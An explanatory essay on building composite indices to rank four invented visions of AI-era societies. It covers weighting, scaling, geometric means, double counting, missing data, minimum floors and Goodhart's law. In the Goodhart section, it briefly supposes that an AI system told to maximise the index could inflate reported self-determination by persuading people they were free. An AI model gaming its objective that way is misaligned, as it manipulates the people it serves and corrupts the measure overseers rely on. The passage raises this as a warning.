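| Vision | Dispersed ownership | Broad surplus | Good relations | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Y | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

In W, most people own part of the AI and share its income, but AI systems make many of the decisions. In X, people have more say than in W, but their incomes are less equal. In Y, everyone receives a generous income but has almost no control over how their society runs. In Z, a few families own most of the AI and keep most of the income, though citizens still govern themselves.

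X is at least as good as Z on every measure and better on three, so X dominates Z. Anyone who accepts the scores and which direction counts as better on each measure should prefer X to Z, whatever weights they use. In every other pair, neither vision dominates the other. For example, W does much better than Y overall, but Y scores slightly higher on surplus.

To rank all four, an evaluator has to combine the scores. Here are five ways to do it.

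| Method | W | X | Y | Z | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.50 | W, X, Y, Z |
| Self-determination has weight 0.4, the others 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.56 | X, W, Z, Y |
| Geometric mean | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.43 | W, X, Z, Y |
| Scores rescaled to the range among the four visions | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.42 | X, W, Z, Y |
| Ownership and surplus merged into one measure | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.58 | X, W, Z, Y |

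W and X always take the top two places, so X always ranks above Z, as dominance requires. But the order of W and X depends on the method, and so does the order of Y and Z.

### Scaling

Indicators come in different units, such as dollars and years, so researchers convert them to a common scale before adding them. A common method is

score = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The best-known index that works this way is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990. It combines health, education and income. *Report of the United Nations Development Programme on statistics of human development* (2010) describes how the limits changed that year. The minimum and maximum for life expectancy went from 25 and 85 years to 20 and 83.2 years, which raised the score of a country with a life expectancy of 70 from 0.75 to 0.79.

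When comparing visions, an evaluator could take the limits from the visions themselves, so that the best one on each measure scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The fourth row of the results table shows the result: X overtakes W. This happens because scores for relations span only 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.8, while scores on the other measures span 0.7. Stretching every measure to run from 0 to 1 makes a small difference in relations count for more than twice as much as before, relative to the other measures. In effect, the evaluator has raised the weight on relations without saying so. Adding a fifth vision could also reorder the first four, if it were extreme enough to move the limits.

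Fixed limits avoid this problem, but somebody has to choose them. This is fairly easy for ownership, since the share of the ten largest owners can't go above 100 percent. It is much harder to describe the society that would score 0 on human-AI relations, or to say whether the difference between 0.2 and 0.4 is as large as the difference between 0.6 and 0.8, as adding up the scores assumes.

### Weighting

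The OECD calls weights value judgements, and this includes equal weights, which express the view that every measure matters the same. The choice between W and X depends entirely on such a judgement. W is 0.4 ahead on both ownership and surplus, and 0.3 behind on both relations and self-determination. If *a* is the combined weight of ownership and surplus, then

W − X = 0.4a − 0.3(1 − a) = 0.7a − 0.3

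This is positive when *a* is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. Two people who disagree about W and X can therefore see what they disagree about. Y is harder to defend because, if the other three measures have equal weights, it ranks first only when the surplus has more than 70 percent of the total weight.

The weights in an index set how large a gain on one measure makes up for a given loss on another. If self-determination has a weight of 0.4 and ownership has 0.2, a gain of 0.1 in self-determination makes up for a loss of 0.2 in ownership. Someone may sincerely say that self-determination is twice as important and still refuse that exchange, so weights don't measure importance in the everyday sense.

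Researchers can ask people about trade-offs directly in conjoint surveys, but the results vary with the country and the options. Another method is to give each expert 100 points to divide among the indicators, then average the results. The OECD recommends this for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because experts find it hard to keep more in mind. It also warns that experts may give points to whatever most urgently needs action instead of what matters most.

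The handbook uses the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations index with eight indicators, to show how much the choice of weighting method can change a ranking. The OECD ranked 23 countries with five sets of weights. Finland came first every time, but Norway's place ranged from fifth to sixteenth.

Norway did best under the "benefit of the doubt" approach, which gives each country the weights that make it look best. For visions, this would mean judging each one by its own author's values. W has the top score for ownership, Y for surplus and X for relations, while X and Z share the top score for self-determination. If each vision could put all its weight on its best measure, all four would get a perfect score, even though X dominates Z. The OECD lists this as a known drawback and suggests limits on the weights, but setting those limits again requires value judgements.

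### Averages that punish low scores

In an ordinary average, a very high score can make up for a very low one. The OECD gives the example of two countries scored on four indicators. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on all four. Both average 6, although life in the two countries would be very different. The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, which gives 2.14 for the uneven country and 6 for the even one.

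UNDP switched the Human Development Index from the ordinary (arithmetic) average to the geometric mean in 2010, so that high achievement in one area would compensate less for low achievement in another. The *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) still use the geometric mean.

The change started an argument that would probably recur with any index of visions. Critics at New York University's Development Research Institute (NYU DRI) complained that it lowered the scores of many countries in sub-Saharan Africa. A defender replied, in NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, that people should judge a method by its principles, not by whether they like the results. The response in NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) agreed that the old formula had been wrong to let a high score on one dimension make up so easily for a low score on another, but objected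 that the solution had created new problems.

The economist Martin Ravallion identified one of them. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra income would keep a country's score the same if its people lived one year less. Under the 2010 formula, this is approximately

value of a year of life = Y × ln(Y/163) / (L − 20)

where Y is yearly income per person in dollars, L is life expectancy, and 163 and 20 are UNDP's minimum values. Zimbabwe's income was then about $176, barely above the minimum, and its life expectancy was about 47. The formula gives roughly $0.50, and Ravallion's own figure is $0.51. A policy that shortened the average life by a year but raised income by 52 cents would have counted as progress. In the richest countries a year of life was worth about $9,000.

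The ordinary average would have done better. With the same limits, it values a year of life at about 10 percent of income in every country, or $18 in Zimbabwe. The geometric mean gives such a low value because Zimbabwe's income score was almost zero. When a score is that low, a tiny increase multiplies it, which greatly raises the whole index. Ravallion found that switching to the geometric mean reduced the value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries.

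The same thing can happen with visions. The geometric mean ranks Y below Z because Y scores only 0.1 for self-determination, and many people would welcome that ranking. But it also lets Y offset a drop in its surplus score from 1.0 to 0.83 by raising self-determination from 0.1 to 0.12, perhaps by holding a yearly consultation. Whoever chooses a formula should work out a few such exchanges and ask whether anyone would accept them. Ravallion complains that UNDP's reports had never discussed the exchanges their own formula implied.

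### Counting the same thing twice

W scores 0.9 on both ownership and surplus, but these scores may reflect a single fact, because ownership largely determines incomes once machines do most of the work. Equal weights would then give that fact half of the total weight. The last row of the results table instead averages the two measures into one and weights the resulting three measures equally, which puts X ahead of W.

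Index builders usually look for double counting by checking whether two indicators rise and fall together. The OECD cautions against relying on this alone. In its example, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website were closely correlated in 2003 (0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but they may still describe different aspects of how firms adopt technology. A correlation would also mean little with only four or five visions to compare.

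An evaluator has to ask why each measure is in the index. Someone who cares about ownership only because it determines incomes can leave it out, since the surplus measure already covers incomes. Someone who cares about the power ownership gives should keep it, but check how much it overlaps with the self-determination measure.

Double counting can also happen inside a measure. Suppose an evaluator uses one indicator each for ownership and surplus, and three each for relations and self-determination. A plain average of all eight gives relations and self-determination three-quarters of the weight. If every indicator has the same score as its measure, W gets 0.60 and X gets 0.73. Averaging within each measure first avoids this extra weight.

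### Gaps and ranges

An index needs a number for every measure, even one that a vision doesn't address. Statisticians often fill gaps with an average or a prediction from similar cases. The statisticians Dempster and Rubin, whom the OECD quotes, called this "both seductive and dangerous", because it encourages people to forget that the data were incomplete. These methods also usually assume that a value isn't missing because of what it would have been. This may be false for visions, for instance if authors skip the question of ownership because their answer would be unpopular.

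Naam's Plural world, one of the five coded visions, has no position on three of the four measures. If a coder gives it 0.7 for self-determination, its average across the four could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.93, because each missing score could be anything from 0 to 1. Any single number in that range would mostly reflect the coder's guesses.

UNDP prefers to leave out countries with gaps in their data. In 2010 it gave Cuba and Iraq no score because different ways of estimating their incomes produced very different results. An evaluator could do the same for visions with too many gaps, and report a range for those with only one or two.

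Even a stated position rarely justifies an exact score. If every score in the invented table could be up to 0.1 too high or too low, X might no longer dominate Z, because their scores for relations and self-determination are close. The averages are more reliable if the errors are independent. In that case, with equal weights, W would still have a higher average than X about 89 percent of the time.

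The OECD recommends testing an index by varying all its uncertain parts, including the weights. If someone drew weights at random, with every combination equally likely, W would score higher than X about 61 percent of the time. In this example, disagreement about values therefore makes the ranking less certain than scoring errors do, so finding out what weights people would accept would help more than coding more carefully.

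### Flourishing Value Theory and minimum floors

A rival framework starts from AI's effects on people rather than who owns and controls it. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that prices, wages and output will become poor guides to what is worth having once machines can do most thinking. An AI discovery might save many lives and cost almost nothing to copy, while a platform might earn a lot by making people dependent on it. Ruan's Flourishing Value Theory defines the value of a system or policy as the lasting difference it makes to people's ability to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it.

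Ruan would record this difference in a profile covering six areas of well-being (physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary), people's agency, who gains and loses, and the risk of disaster. Two firms might install identical AI systems and both halve the human hours they need. One dismisses staff quickly and passes the savings to shareholders, while the other shortens the working week and shares its profits. Their profiles would be very different even though their productivity figures could be the same.

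Ruan's profile covers some things the four measures miss, such as health and the environment, but it is even further from being usable. Ruan gives no formula or threshold values, and a vision rarely describes the alternative the theory would compare it with. Some entries, such as the "collective expansion of consciousness", would be extremely hard to score. The profile also leaves out the welfare of AI systems, although Ruan would revise this if there were credible evidence that they had any. The two approaches could work together, since Ruan accepts that the same technology can be good or bad depending on who owns and governs it.

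Ruan's most useful idea for comparing visions is the floor, a minimum below which no gain elsewhere makes up for a loss. There would be floors for basic needs such as health, for agency, for the treatment of minorities and for the natural environment. A vision that falls below any of these floors would fail, whatever its total score.

With a floor of 0.2 on every measure, Y fails because it scores 0.1 for self-determination. A floor of 0.3 also rules out Z, which scores 0.2 for ownership. W and X pass at any floor up to 0.5. A floor can therefore settle some choices without weights, but someone has to set its level, and Ruan thinks this should be decided democratically, not by a formula.

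Hard floors can give absurd results near the boundary. With a floor of 0.2, a society that scored 0.19 on ownership and 1 on everything else would fail, and one that scored 0.2 on all four measures would pass. If scores can be wrong by 0.1, the difference between 0.19 and 0.2 is meaningless. Ruan also allows steep penalties for low scores, which would avoid the sudden drop. An evaluator could also treat a score below the floor as a warning that a vision needs a closer look.

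Floors make the most sense when they describe something specific that people would refuse to trade away. "Nobody goes hungry" and "citizens can remove their rulers" are easier to defend as floors than a score of 0.2.

### Values without a common unit

A deeper objection to combining the measures is that freedom and income may have no common unit. The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes this from the claim that they cannot be compared. People can often say that a large gain in one value is better than a tiny gain in another without being able to say how much of one equals a given amount of the other.

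Suppose someone thinks hard about W and X and concludes that neither is better. Then W improves slightly, and its surplus score rises from 0.90 to 0.92. If W and X had been equal, the improved W would now be better than X. Yet many people would still say that neither is better. Chang concludes that two options can be "on a par", which is different from being equal. An index can't represent this, because one number is always higher than, lower than or equal to another.

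A sceptic can answer that the person is just unsure, and that more thought or information would reveal a preference. It is hard to tell who is right, because being torn between two options feels much the same either way. People also often have to choose between such values, for example when they turn down a better-paid job to stay near their families. But the choice doesn't prove that they found an exchange rate, since they may have committed to one kind of life.

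In practice, both views are reasons not to read much into W's lead of 0.05. Ruan accepts that a comparison may produce only a partial ranking, in which some options are clearly better than others and the rest stay unranked. Among the invented visions, X would rank above Z, but W and X might stay unranked relative to each other. Kim and colleagues see a similar problem with power, because one actor may have more resources and another may have better ways of using them. Their method would allow either a total or a separate comparison on each dimension.

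### When the measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments rely on them for control. "Goodhart's law" now refers to the broader idea that a measure stops being useful when it becomes a target.

Suppose ten companies each own 7 percent of the world's AI chips, so the ten largest owners hold 70 percent. A government then limits the top ten to 40 percent. Each company splits its chips equally between two subsidiaries, and the top ten now hold 35 percent, although the same ten boards still control the same chips. Counting ultimate owners would close this loophole, but the companies would look for another.

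Visions are even easier to adjust, because authors only have to change the text. If a group published an influential ranking, authors could add a sentence about "meaningful human control" and score higher without changing anything else about the society they describe. Coders could guard against this by giving credit only when the author explains how the control would work.

The danger would be greatest if somebody told a powerful AI system to maximise the index. The system might raise reported self-determination just by persuading people that they were free. Ruan therefore advises against using any such measure as a model's only goal. To make gaming harder, Ruan suggests changing the indicators from time to time, putting independent bodies in charge of them, combining numbers with interviews and other evidence, and hiring auditors to look for ways to cheat. These steps would also make it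 harder to compare scores from different years.

Kim and colleagues want their index to influence policy, as the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index does for mergers. That influence would give people a reason to game it, which is the problem Goodhart's law describes. An index that nobody acted on would avoid this problem, but there would be little reason to build it.

### One index or four separate measures

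Supporters of a single index say it attracts attention. UNDP says people widely regard the Human Development Index as the main alternative to judging countries by income alone, a status that a table of separate statistics might never have gained. An index also makes it easier to follow change over time. Kim and colleagues hope their index will shift the debate about AI from what systems can do to who holds power.

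Opponents of composite indices object mainly to their arbitrary weights. The OECD adds that an index can hide a serious failure in one area, and that people can misuse it to support a policy they already favour. It insists that builders publish their methods and let readers break the index down into its component measures, but it doesn't take sides on whether to use indices.

UNDP recently faced a similar choice, and its 2026 report introduced a Nature Relationship Index alongside the Human Development Index instead of merging the two. According to Sky TG24's *Nuovo indice Onu sul rapporto con la natura* (2026), the new index covers how close people live to nature, whether they use it with respect, and how well they protect it. Researchers considered over 200 indicators and consulted almost 400 experts before scoring 152 countries and territories from 0 to 1.

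Keeping the human development and nature indices separate revealed patterns that a merged index would have hidden. The United States ranks 17th for human development but 124th for its relationship with nature. According to WAM's *Global human development progress slows to lowest level since COVID-19* (2026), countries with the lowest and highest human development have almost the same average score for nature (0.62 and 0.61), and those in the middle do worst.

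The new index is also a precedent for scoring a relationship, which the measure of human-AI relations would have to do. But it covers only how people treat nature and how much contact they have with it. An evaluator of human-AI relations would need indicators for both how people treat AIs and how AIs treat people.

A single number is less useful for comparing visions than for comparing countries. The Technology Achievement Index condensed eight indicators for 72 countries, or 576 figures, too many to take in at a glance. Five visions with four measures make only 20 entries, few enough to read in full. A single score would save little effort and would hide what people are choosing between.

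Readers who still want a total could calculate their own. In 2010 UNDP put a tool online that let users choose indicators, group them and set their own weights. A similar tool for visions could show the four scores with their ranges, mark the visions that others dominate or that fall below a floor, and let readers adjust the weights to see when the order changes. W stays ahead of X as long as ownership and surplus together have at least 43 percent of the weight, so someone who favoured W could decide whether to defend a weight that high.
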